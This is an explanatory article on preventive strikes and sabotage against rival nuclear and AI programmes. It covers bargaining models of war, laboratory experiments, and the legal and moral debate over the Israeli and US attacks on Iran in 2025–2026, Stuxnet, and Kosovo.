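# Preventive strikes and sabotage against rival nuclear and AI programmes: legitimacy and alliance effects

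## What is a preventive strike, and who judges whether it is legitimate?

A preventive strike is an attack on a rival that is not about to attack, meant to stop it from gaining a capability that could threaten the attacker later. The standard example is Israel's bombing in June 1981 of Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Iraq had no bomb, but Israel suspected that Iraq would later use the reactor for military purposes, as Rise to Peace's *Prevention or Provocation?* (2025) recounts. States have since bombed, hacked and sabotaged nuclear programmes in Syria and Iran for much the same reason, and since 2025 some strategists have proposed threatening rivals' artificial intelligence (AI) projects with similar attacks. Whether such an attack benefits the attacker depends partly on how others judge it.

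### Preventive, pre-emptive, covert

A state launches a pre-emptive strike when it believes that a rival is about to attack. On 5 June 1967, with Egyptian troops massed in Sinai, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, starting the Six-Day War. Textbooks often treat this as the model of pre-emption, though lawyers still dispute it. Menachem Begin, a minister in the Israeli government at the time, defended the decision in words that would also fit a preventive war: "We will take the initiative and attack the enemy" (quoted in Bracka 2025, *Strike first, argue later*).

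Sabotage is deliberate damage to a programme by cyber, covert or physical means, short of open military attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at speeds that wrecked them. Covert action is an operation whose sponsor hides or denies its role. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, was shot dead on a road outside Tehran in November 2020; Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim the killing. Sabotage refers to the method and covert to whether the sponsor admits its role, so an operation can be both, as Stuxnet was. The choice of target does not determine whether an operation is covert. *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (Cohen and Shany, 2025) recounts that Israel openly targeted nuclear scientists when it attacked Iran in June 2025.

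Attackers nearly always call their strikes "pre-emptive" because the word makes them sound more legitimate than "preventive" would. Tom Nichols, an American national-security scholar quoted by the pro-Israel blog Elder of Ziyon (2025), writes that a preventive attacker removes the source of a threat by surprise and on its own timetable. Tradition and law accept pre-emptive strikes, which aim to disrupt an imminent attack, but the international community has long regarded preventive ones as illegal and immoral.

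When the United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026, Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, announced a "preemptive strike" and President Trump spoke of "imminent threats", according to JNS's *Israel, US strike Iran* (2026). Yet an Israeli defence official said that the attack had been planned for months and its date set weeks earlier, according to News Ghana's *Israel and US Strike Iran in Joint Military Operation* (2026). American and Iranian negotiators had held a round of indirect talks two days before the attack. Planning alone proves little, because armies plan for many contingencies, but a date set weeks ahead is harder to reconcile with the claim that an enemy attack was imminent. In July Katz still described both attacks on Iran as "proactive, preemptive strikes", according to DeCamp's *Katz Says Israel Could Launch a ‘Pre-Emptive’ Attack on Iran* (2026),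 published on the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com. The distinction between preemptive and preventive strikes is also sometimes lost in translation. The Bulgarian article *Тръмп и Нетаняху влезли в конфликт заради Иран* (2026) uses "превантивен удар", a preventive strike, in quotation marks.

The same argument had arisen over Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. 36th Parallel's *Preventive versus pre-emptive strikes* (2025) objected that Iran was not about to attack Israel. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic pointed out, in The Times of Israel's *Do Tehran’s nuclear program and terror proxies legally justify Israel’s attack* (2025), that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu himself put an Iranian bomb months away. Writers at the law forum Just Security noted that the Israeli military had said "preemptive strike" without mentioning a right of self-defence, which suggests that its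 spokesmen were addressing the public more than any court.

### Who judges

Legality, moral justification and perceived legitimacy are easily confused. An attack is legal if it meets the rules of international law, and morally justified if the attacker has good enough reason for the harm it does. Perceived legitimacy is a given audience's belief that the attack was rightful, whether or not it was lawful, and researchers can measure it with surveys. Nichols allows that a preventive attacker "may be justified" while reporting that most of the world thinks such attacks illegal. Lawyers also disagree about legality. On imminence, the test of how close a feared attack must be before force is allowed, the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) and its *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* reach opposite conclusions about the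 June 2025 strikes.

Whether a strike seems legitimate depends on who is judging, and each audience's view matters to the attacker because of what that audience can give or withhold. The attacker's own citizens vote and bear the retaliation. Allies supply bases, airspace and weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Katz: Israel Says US Bombers Used its Bases to Strike Iran* (2026) reported Katz's statement in July 2026 that American warplanes had flown from Israeli bases to strike Iran; an ally that thought the war wrongful could have refused the use of its bases. Third states can condemn the attack or impose sanctions, and they may later cite it as a precedent for an attack of their own. Some of the most vocal outside judges are not states. The International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* quotes a group of UN human rights experts who called the 2025 strikes "a blatant act of aggression".

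The target also judges the strike when it decides whether to retaliate, whether to rebuild, and whether to believe any later promise that compliance will keep it safe. It can also try to influence the other audiences. When Katz threatened a third attack, Iran's foreign minister appealed to Israel's most important ally, replying that the United States must "muzzle" Israel.

Leaders worried about these audiences long before nuclear weapons existed. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly Berlin supported Austria's plans against Serbia. He feared that if Germany looked like the aggressor, he could lose the Social Democrats' support at home and harden British opinion against him. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) uses this case to illustrate why governments misrepresent their intentions. It also gives the best-known account of why a state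 might attack early.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so two governments that agree about who would win should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Fearon argues that one obstacle is the commitment problem. A state growing in power cannot credibly promise not to use that power later, because no court above the two states can enforce the promise, so its rival has a reason to attack now.

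Suppose two states are competing for a prize worth 100, such as influence over a region. The stronger state would win a war today with probability 0.7, but only 0.4 once its rival completes a weapons programme. Each side would lose 10 by fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth 70 − 10 = 60 to the stronger state. If it waits, the rival could get 60 − 10 = 50 by fighting and would accept no settlement worth less. The stronger state could then keep at most 50, which is the 40 it would expect from a war before losses plus the 10 that the rival avoids losing by staying at peace.

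The attack would leave the rival with 30 − 10 = 20, so the rival would much rather avoid it. Today, both states would be better off with a permanent division of 65 to 35 in the stronger state's favour than with an attack. But once the programme is complete, the rival can get 50 by fighting and will not settle for 35, and both governments can foresee this.

The rival can still pay the stronger state in advance. Suppose the prize is an income of 100 a year and war causes a lasting loss of 10 a year to each side. The rival can hand over the whole 100 this year and 50 every year after. The stronger state would get a steady 60 a year by attacking, so its choice depends on how much it cares about the future. If it values each year's income at a fraction δ of the previous year's, it does better by attacking when it is patient enough that δ is above 0.8.

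If the stronger state also loses allied support worth 12 by attacking, war yields 48, less than the 50 it can have by waiting, and no degree of patience makes the attack worthwhile. If the lost support were worth only 9, war would yield 51, and a sufficiently patient state would still attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, meaning whatever is left of the prize after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting. With side 1 rising, he writes it as

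δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where B is the total value to be divided and M₁(t) and M₂(t) are the amounts that each side could lock in by force at time t. In the example, for a state that values the future almost as much as the present, the rival's amount rises from 20 to 50, a shift of 30. The surplus is 100 − (20 + 60) = 20, so there is war. Losing the allies cuts the attacker's amount to 48 and widens the surplus to 32, just enough to hold the peace.

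That result is fragile because it assumes that the stronger state will get the best available deal once it has become the weaker one. This is true in Powell's version of the game, where the declining state makes the offers. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes them and concedes only what its opponent could win by fighting, which is 40 − 10 = 30. If the attacker is patient, an attack worth 48 is still better than a later settlement worth 30. The same level of allied disapproval may therefore stop one preventive war but not another, depending on how much the rival is likely to concede.

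In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The problem does not depend on either government having bad intentions, since it arises even when each understands the other's motives perfectly. If the rising state can reliably give up some source of its new strength, it has an incentive to do so, because that may prevent the attack. European powers once did something similar, called "compensation", by allowing each other matching gains in territory.

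Fearon treats pre-emption separately from preventive war, comparing it to two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace but cannot trust each other not to shoot first. Powell shows that the two problems share a mechanism, because a state that waits gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. Fearon thinks preventive motives are more common in practice. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but he is more careful about 1914. He argues that German fear of Russia's growth made Berlin more willing to take risks, and that the war also had other causes.

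*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The essay warns of "pre-emptive war" before one state achieves it. That war would be preventive under the definitions above.

The arithmetic leaves out two things that dominate real decisions. The first is uncertainty about what the rival is building. If the programme comes to nothing, power stays where it is, and the stronger state can hope to keep as much as 80. At even odds, waiting is worth the average of 80 and 50, which is 65, more than attacking. Even a very patient state should attack only if it puts the chance of a completed programme above two thirds.

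The arithmetic also assumes that an attack produces a permanent winner, but an air raid may miss or only delay the programme. If a failed strike leaves the attacker with the later deal minus what it loses by attacking (50 − 10 = 40), the strike must succeed more than half the time to be worth launching, even without counting lost allies. Trump declared Iran's nuclear sites "completely and totally obliterated" in June 2025, according to TRT World's *From Iraq to Iran*, but he was bombing Iran again eight months later.

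### Shifting power in the laboratory

Historians can rarely tell how much weight a leader gave to the future, so Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested Fearon's game in a laboratory. He paired 72 students anonymously. One player proposed how to divide a pie worth one point, and the other accepted or rejected the offer. Rejection represented war. Both players lost 0.2 points, and a lottery gave one of them the whole pie for the rest of the match. The proposer's chance of winning was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in every later one. After each round, the computer continued the match with a fixed probability, which was 0.7 for half the students and 0.3 for the others. Each point was worth a dollar.

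Under Fearon's condition, the responder should reject every first-round offer when the match is likely to continue, and should accept a sufficiently generous one when it is not. The students played everyone in their session once, then played everyone again. In the first pass, the two groups rejected first-round offers about equally often (54% and 55%). In the second, they rejected 63% when the match was likely to continue and 51% when it was not, a gap that chance could plausibly produce (p = .08, one-sided). The gap was much larger for offers of 0.7 and above (61% against 35%), where the theory predicts the largest difference.

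The students moved towards the theory as they gained experience, but a 51% rate of "war" is high for a group in which the theory allows for peace. Proposers in that group offered less than the model required, which explains some of the fighting. A larger limitation is that power shifted by the same amount in both groups, and only the chance of further rounds differed. The experiment therefore shows that a longer future can make a given shift more dangerous, but it cannot show that the shift itself produces conflict.

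Tingley's *Rising Power on the Mind* reports survey experiments that varied the size of a shift in power. Respondents read about a dispute in which the United States was losing power relative to a rival. The larger the shift, the more they doubted the rival's promises and the more they supported force. An earlier public commitment to the existing division of territory weakened this effect, although in theory such promises should make no difference. When the United States was instead the rising power, most respondents did not want to exploit its advantage. This finding casts some doubt on the assumption that a stronger rival will always take what it can, though survey answers from the public are weak evidence of how leaders would decide.

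### The main cases

The attacks below grew in scale, and they differ in how far the attacker admitted responsibility. The American part of the June 2025 campaign, code-named Midnight Hammer and discussed in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *America’s Airstrikes on Iran* (2025), struck nuclear sites. The February 2026 attack had wider aims. AP's *U.S., Israel launch attack on Iran* (2026) reported that Trump urged Iranians to rise up against their government, so prevention was at most part of the attack's purpose.

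| Date | Attacker and target | Means | What the attacker admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 1981 | Israel; Osirak reactor, Iraq | Air raid | Claimed it at once, as self-defence |
| 6 September 2007 | Israel; suspected reactor near Deir ez-Zor, Syria | Air raid | Kept official silence until 2018 |
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | United States and Israel, by most accounts; centrifuges at Natanz, Iran | Computer worm | Neither government has formally claimed it |
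| June 2025 | Israel, from 13 June, later joined by the United States; Iranian nuclear sites, scientists, commanders and missile forces | Some 200 aircraft in the first wave, with drones from bases inside Iran (Cohen and Shany) | Claimed openly; Israel said "preemptive" |
| From 28 February 2026 | United States and Israel; Iran's leadership, security forces and missiles | Joint air campaign; an April ceasefire collapsed, and fighting paused again in late July after 13 nights of US strikes (Asharq Al-Awsat) | Claimed openly; Israel said "preemptive", Trump "imminent threats" |

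## What does international law permit?

Israel and the United States maintained that both of their attacks on Iran were lawful. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibits member states from using or threatening force against one another's territory or independence. The Charter allows two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which includes helping another state resist an attack. A state that uses force bears the burden of justifying it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) stressed during the war, and must report to the Council at once if it relies on Article 51.

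Customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, also requires force in self-defence to be necessary and proportionate. Lawyers trace both conditions to an incident in December 1837, when a British force crossed the Niagara River from Canada into New York, seized the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada, and set it on fire. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, answered in 1841 that Britain would have to show that the necessity was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had done nothing excessive. The British government accepted this standard and insisted that it had met it.

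Webster's sentence became the usual test for striking first, though it fits that purpose awkwardly. The steamer Britain attacked was already supplying the rebels, and no treaty of the time banned war. His wording comes close to prohibiting a strike on a reactor that has yet to produce a bomb. The United States took that view in 1981, when it joined the rest of the Security Council in condemning the Osirak raid. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, quotes the US reasoning in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" is not a sufficient ground for force.

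### How early may a state act?

The strictest reading of Article 51 allows a state to fight back only once an armed attack has begun. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, told the International Bar Association that pre-emptive strikes are always illegal unless the Security Council authorises them. The words "if an armed attack occurs" support her view. The strict reading also has a practical advantage, because outsiders can verify that an attack has happened, whereas the evidence that one is coming is usually held by the government that wants to strike. But it requires a state to absorb the first blow, and even strict lawyers find it hard to apply consistently. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025) starts from the need for an "actual armed attack", then faults Israel's strikes of June 2025 because Iran had launched no "ongoing or imminent" one, which is a looser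 test.

The United States and some other governments accept that a state may strike first against an imminent attack. They read the word "inherent" in Article 51 of the UN Charter to mean that the drafters kept the older right of self-defence, including Webster's test. They can also argue that no government would obey a rule that required it to wait while an enemy fuelled its missiles. This position still permits force only against an attack that somebody has decided to launch, so outsiders can look for evidence of that decision.

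In the older sense of the word, an attack is "imminent" when it is about to happen. Some governments and lawyers now call a threat imminent when the defender is about to lose its last good chance to stop it. Israel, Britain and Australia have advanced this "last window of opportunity" view, according to Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026). Its best-known source is a 2012 article by Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office. He proposed weighing how immediate and how probable an attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much harm it would do, and whether the defender will get another chance to prevent it.

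Bethlehem was writing about armed groups such as terrorist cells, which hide and give no warning. Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, law professors and former US government lawyers, applied his reasoning to a state's nuclear programme in *Israel’s attack on Iran’s nuclear weapons program is fully justified* (2025), published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. They argued that Israel could hardly defend itself against a finished Iranian bomb, and that its leaders could therefore reasonably regard 13 June as the "last feasible opportunity" to act.

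Every state facing the commitment problem has a closing window in which to act. If that alone made a threat imminent, the test would exclude almost nothing. The test restrains states only if the attacker must also show that its rival has decided to attack once the window shuts, or very probably will. Corn and Kittrie rest this part of their case on Iranian leaders' repeated vows to destroy Israel. Those vows are evidence of hostility, but Iranian leaders had been making them for decades, so they do little to explain why June 2025 was the time to strike.

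A third group of lawyers would drop the requirement of imminence when the danger is grave enough. Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, made the strongest case for this in a footnote to a statement of April 2026, which appears in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that no sensible right of self-defence could oblige a state to wait until an openly hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch. By then defence would be futile, so the last effective chance to act comes before the enemy has the weapon. Governments also build such weapons in secret, which leaves their targets little warning. Expected losses can also seem to justify a strike, since a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a million people is an expected loss of 10,000, more than many air campaigns kill. Völkerrechtsblog's *Evaluating Israel’s Strikes in Iran*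 (2025) openly argues that Israel's attack met the criteria for "preventive self-defense".

Few international lawyers accept a general right of preventive self-defence. Cohen and Shany, who wrote one of the most careful defences of Israel's attack, reject it and think the June strikes were probably unlawful if they were preventive. Finucane says the US government has never adopted the doctrine either. He adds in a later Just Security article, *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), that the International Court of Justice, when asked in the 1990s about the legality of nuclear weapons, declined to hold that merely possessing them is an unlawful threat. If possession does not give other states a right to attack, it is hard to see how building a weapon could.

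Other states could also use the argument for preventive strikes. Most governments believe Israel has nuclear weapons, and it has bombed Iran repeatedly. Iranian lawyers could use the same reasoning to claim a right to strike Israel's reactor at Dimona.

### Stretching imminence, 2002 to 2004

The best-known attempt to loosen the rule is the *National Security Strategy* that George W. Bush's administration published in 2002, a year after the attacks of 11 September. The administration noted that lawyers had usually looked for visible signs of an imminent attack, such as armies massing at a border. It argued that terrorists and "rogue states" with weapons of mass destruction would give no such signs, so the United States had to adapt the concept of imminence to the enemy's capabilities and objectives. The greater the threat, it said, the stronger the case for acting "even if uncertainty remains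 as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

Bush's officials called this pre-emption, although an attack of unknown date can't be described as imminent. Finucane points out that when the United States invaded Iraq the following year, its lawyers claimed that Iraq had broken the terms of a ceasefire the Security Council had imposed, instead of using the doctrine.

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a High-level Panel of sixteen senior figures to review the rules. Their December 2004 report, *A More Secure World*, accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. If a threat is real but not imminent, such as a hostile state acquiring the capability to make nuclear weapons, the panel said that a government with good arguments and good evidence for preventive action should take them to the Security Council, which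 can authorise force. The panel held that the government may not act alone, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all" and the risk to world order would be too great.

The obvious objection is that any of the five permanent members can veto Council action. The panel answered that a threat that is not imminent leaves time, by definition, for persuasion, deterrence and containment, and for raising the military option again. That will not satisfy a government convinced that its chance to act is disappearing. But the attacks on Iran are a poor example of a blocked Council, because neither attacker asked it for permission. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* argues that they would not have found the nine votes needed for a resolution even without a veto.

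### What Israel and the United States told the UN

The case for attacking Iran changed over time. *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025* (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025), from Israel's ambassador and foreign minister, described the attack Israel had begun four days earlier as an operation against an "existential and imminent threat". The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), signed by Dorothy Shea, then running the mission, explained the American bombing of Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Ambassador Michael Waltz defended the second war in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), and Rubinstein's statement came six weeks later.

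| Document | Armed attack relied on | Imminence | Peaceful means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 17 June 2025 (Danon and Sa’ar) | Iran's missile barrages of April and October 2024; attacks by armed groups that Iran supports | "Imminent threat" from the nuclear and missile programmes, and from further Iranian attacks | Diplomacy "proved ineffective" |
| United States, 27 June 2025 (US Mission to the United Nations) | Decades of Iranian attacks on Israel and on US forces | The word does not appear | "Exhausted" |
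| United States, 10 March 2026 (US Mission to the United Nations) | An "ongoing international armed conflict", with incidents going back to 1979 | Any analysis must take account of "decades" of Iranian conduct | "Attempted and exhausted" |
| US State Department, 21 April 2026 (Jewish Virtual Library) | The same conflict, "at the very least, since June 2025" | Expressly not relied on | Talks in 2025 and early 2026 failed |

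Trump spoke publicly of "imminent threats" while his lawyers were moving away from the idea. Israel's letter relies heavily on imminence, but over an unusually long time scale. Sa'ar listed among the threats a plan to build 10,000 ballistic missiles "within the next three years". He also called the operation the last window "to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons", which concerns a capability rather than a decision to use it. He did refer to imminent Iranian attacks, but gave no date or plan that other governments could assess.

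Sa'ar never cited Article 51 or expressly claimed self-defence, as Adil Haque noted in Just Security. Three months later, Israel made a fuller case in *Operation "Rising Lion" and the Iranian nuclear program and ballistic missiles threat* (2025), a working paper by its Permanent Mission to the United Nations for the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The paper gives far more technical detail, including claims that Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60% and had worked on neutron initiators, which start a bomb's chain reaction. It also links the argument that Iran posed an imminent threat to the argument that the two states were already at war, which the letter had connected only loosely.

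The Americans faced a different difficulty in June 2025. Shea reported an act of collective self-defence but described its purpose as "eliminating Iran's nuclear programme". Israel had attacked Iran first, and Iran was firing missiles at Israel by then, so whether the United States was helping a victim depends on whether Israel's own attack was lawful. The International Court of Justice also held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that the victim must ask for help. Neither American letter mentions an Israeli request, which first appears in Rubinstein's statement. Iran replied in a letter (United Nations, 2025) that the whole claim was a "false pretence of pre-emptive self-defence".

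Finucane, who used to help draft such letters, found Waltz's letter of March 2026 unconvincing on nearly every element. Waltz did not identify the Iranian attack on Israel that was supposed to trigger collective self-defence. He cited the violence of Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis without explaining why the law should treat it as Iran's. Any right of self-defence created by the 1979 hostage crisis expired long ago, and the United States did not invoke it even when it fought Iran at sea in 1987 and 1988. Shortly before the war, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that Iran was "not enriching right now". The head of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned in March, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat.

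The case for necessity is also weak. Waltz wrote that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith, but the Omani mediators said shortly before the attack that technical talks would continue the following week. Finucane also blames Trump for abandoning the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, though that bears more on who caused the crisis than on whether any peaceful option remained in February 2026. He argues more persuasively, in his reply to the State Department, that even if the talks had failed, their failure would not have created a right to attack a state that was not about to attack.

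The two American operations look quite different on proportionality. In 2025 the United States hit three sites in an action that Shea described as "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme". By 2026 the stated objectives covered missiles, missile factories, the navy and "other security infrastructure". Only a very large threat could make force on that scale proportionate, but the lawyers defending the operation had just dropped the claim that the threat was imminent.

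### The claim that the war had never stopped

Defenders of the 2025 and 2026 attacks on Iran stopped arguing that an Iranian attack was imminent because they thought they had a better argument. If Iran was already at war with Israel and the United States, the attacks were not new uses of force, and nobody had to prove that another Iranian attack was about to come. This is the strongest legal defence available, and Cohen and Shany made the most persuasive case for it in June 2025.

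One argument for the legality of Israel's June 2025 strikes on Iran is that they escalated an existing war. Armed groups had been attacking Israel with Iranian support since October 2023. The International Court of Justice has said that a state "substantially involved" in such attacks may itself be met with force in self-defence, though supplying arms alone is not enough. Iran then attacked Israel directly in April and October 2024, Israel struck back each time, and Iranian commanders kept promising a third round. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a conflict ends only when one can reasonably rule out a resumption of fighting, which nobody could do in June 2025. On this argument, a state already at war may respond to a serious new danger somewhat earlier than it could in peacetime.

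Cohen and Shany thought that each major escalation must still be necessary and proportionate, but they admitted that a firm verdict would need intelligence that governments will probably never release. Rubinstein, by contrast, wrote that a state in a continuing conflict need not reassess necessity and proportionality at all, although he believed that the American campaign would pass such a reassessment.

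Finucane replies that the theory confuses the law on conduct during a war, which applies as soon as a war exists, whoever is to blame, with the law on whether a state may resort to force. Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014, yet no one would accept this as a defence of Russia's invasion in 2022. By the ICRC's standard, capturing a single soldier can start an armed conflict, so under the theory any border incident could suspend the rules on resorting to force. Rubinstein relied on a 2016 speech by one of his predecessors, Brian Egan, who said that a state need not show imminence again before each strike. But Egan was speaking of a state that had already "lawfully resorted to force", and of war against armed groups.

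Who started the conflict remains an open question. Iran's barrage of April 2024 followed an Israeli strike that killed Iranian officers in Damascus, and its October barrage followed the killings of a Hamas leader in Tehran and an Iranian general in Lebanon. O'Connell told the International Bar Association that armed conflict means an exchange of organised fighting, and that none was taking place on 13 June. *Rebutting the Case for Israel’s June 2025 Strikes as Lawful Self-Defense*, published by the national-security site Lawfare, warns that if "continuous self-defense" covers attacks made months later to destroy a capability, the line between defence and aggression disappears.

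The theory is strongest for Israel in June 2025, when its last direct exchange of fire with Iran was less than eight months past and the Houthis were still firing rockets. It is much weaker for the United States in February 2026. Rubinstein named no Iranian attack on either country since the June ceasefire. He also wrote that no party had declared the hostilities over, although Trump had announced their "Official END" and the State Department had listed Iran and Israel among "8 wars" that he had ended. Under Rubinstein's approach, a ceasefire would offer very little protection, because Iran, which regards itself as the victim of June 2025, could have claimed the same right to resume firing whenever it chose.

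Most of the lawyers who commented publicly in 2026 thought the second attack was illegal. *Over 100 international law experts warn* (Dannenbaum, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026), signed by more than 100 specialists based in the United States, called it a clear violation of the UN Charter. People who sign open letters are not a random sample of the profession, but Secretary-General António Guterres reached the same conclusion on the first day, according to AP's *US and Israeli attacks on Iran put further strain on international law*. A court is unlikely to settle the matter. Iran, Israel and the United States are not members of the International Criminal Court, which could act only if the Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral.

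### Where sabotage fits

An air raid is clearly a use of force. Sabotage is harder to classify, and the classification determines what the victim may legally do in response.

The most widely cited attempt to apply international law to computer operations is the *Tallinn Manual* of 2013, a non-binding text by experts invited by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia. It treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. Damaging machinery qualifies, and the experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force. They disagreed over whether it was also an armed attack. Some thought the damage made it one, unless its sponsors could justify it as anticipatory self-defence. The experts also disagreed over whether such damage could start an international armed conflict.

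The disagreement matters because only an armed attack allows the victim to respond with force. In the Nicaragua case the court reserved that term for "the most grave forms" of force. On this view, Stuxnet might have been an illegal use of force against Iran in 2010 without giving Iran the right to respond with force. The United States, however, holds that any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defence. By that doctrine, an American government that sponsored something like Stuxnet would give its target a right to respond with force.

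Operations that break nothing may still be illegal. They may count as unlawful intervention, which means coercing a state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Iran's nuclear programme is not entirely such a matter, since Iran had accepted limits on it under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They may also breach sovereignty. France holds that penetrating another state's computer systems can do so, but Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. Code that sits in a plant's network without doing damage might therefore be illegal in France's view and lawful in Britain's.

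A state could also defend sabotage as a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that a wronged state commits to make the wrongdoer comply with its obligations. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts such rules, set out the conditions in 2001. A countermeasure must respond to an earlier breach, be proportionate to it, be reversible as far as possible, and involve no force. Locking a plant's operators out of their computers until inspectors return might meet these conditions, but making centrifuges spin until they break would not. Israel never joined the NPT, so it cannot easily present Iran's violations of that treaty as a wrong done to itself.

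Destructive sabotage is no easier to justify than bombing. A worm that wrecks centrifuges to stop a future weapon faces the same Article 51 objections as a missile that does so. But a government that has not admitted sending the worm does not write to the Security Council to justify it, so nobody has any stated reasons to hold it to.

### Illegal but legitimate

A government can lose the legal argument and still persuade people that it was right. The usual precedent is Kosovo. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, without Security Council authorisation, to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling Kosovo Albanians. The following year an independent commission under Richard Goldstone, a South African judge, and Carl Tham, a Swedish politician, concluded that the campaign had been "illegal but legitimate". It found that NATO had broken the UN Charter, but that diplomacy had failed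 and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. Many governments evidently took a similar view at the time, since the Security Council voted twelve to three against Russia's proposal to condemn the bombing.

Shany and Cohen disagree with *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a reply to them by other lawyers, about whether the 2026 attack on Iran belongs in the same category. According to the reply, Shany and Cohen now accept that the war can't be justified as a response to an actual or imminent attack by Iran. They asked instead, with reservations, whether the mild reaction of several Western governments might reflect a belief that the rules no longer serve states under existential threat. The reply rejects this idea outright and attributes the mild reaction to fear of Trump and hopes for a good outcome. Silence is consistent with either explanation, and governments seldom explain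 why they have kept quiet.

The critics' case is stronger when they compare the two wars. NATO acted as an alliance and for a stated humanitarian purpose. The United States and Israel sought no international body's approval and offered no general rule that they would let other states use against them. Their campaign also went far beyond what protecting Iranian protesters could require.

Preventive strikes also differ from Kosovo in the evidence available to justify them. In 1999 journalists could interview refugees at the border, and the commission could later examine what had happened to them. A preventive strike responds to a harm that has not occurred and, if the strike succeeds, never will, so its defenders can only ask others to trust their estimate of what the rival would have done.

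## Can attacking first be morally justified?

By simple arithmetic, even a shaky estimate of what a rival will do may be enough to justify a strike. Suppose a government believes there is a 20% chance that a rival's weapons programme will lead to an attack killing 100,000 people. An air strike would kill 500 people and halve that chance. The expected death toll is 20,000 if the government waits (0.20 × 100,000) and 10,500 if it strikes (0.10 × 100,000 + 500), so striking saves 9,500 lives on average.

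The result hardly depends on the 20%. Halving a chance *p* saves *p*/2 × 100,000 lives, which is more than 500 whenever *p* is above 1%. The government could be overstating the danger almost twentyfold and the sum would still favour the strike. Many states could put the danger from a rival above 1%, which is a reason to suspect that something is missing from the sum.

The average also doesn't show that the strike would help in only 10 out of 100 such cases. In 80, the rival would never have attacked, and in another 10 it would attack despite the strike. In those 90 cases, each strike would kill 500 people without saving anyone.

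### Sufficient threat

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer rejects any attack that is "merely preventive" because it wrongs the people it kills. He argues that soldiers whose country might one day become dangerous have threatened nobody and are doing what every army does in peacetime, whereas soldiers massed for an invasion are part of an aggressive plan.

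Yet Walzer also finds Webster's standard, which requires that there be "no moment for deliberation", too strict. He proposes "sufficient threat" instead, which requires a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent a real danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. Boastful speeches don't meet this test, and neither does an ordinary arms build-up, unless it breaks a limit that the two sides have formally or tacitly accepted. Walzer wants evidence of what a neighbour is doing now, whereas Emer de Vattel, the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, looked to its past ambition and growing power.

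Walzer's main example is the Six-Day War. In mid-May 1967 Egypt began moving its army into Sinai and expelled the UN force there. On 22 May it closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. A week later President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel, and Jordan then put its army under Egyptian command. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to attack first, because Nasser would have won a great victory just by keeping the straits closed and his army in place. He still calls the Israeli strike legitimate, because waiting would have left Israel open to attack at any time. Egypt could leave its regular troops on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long.

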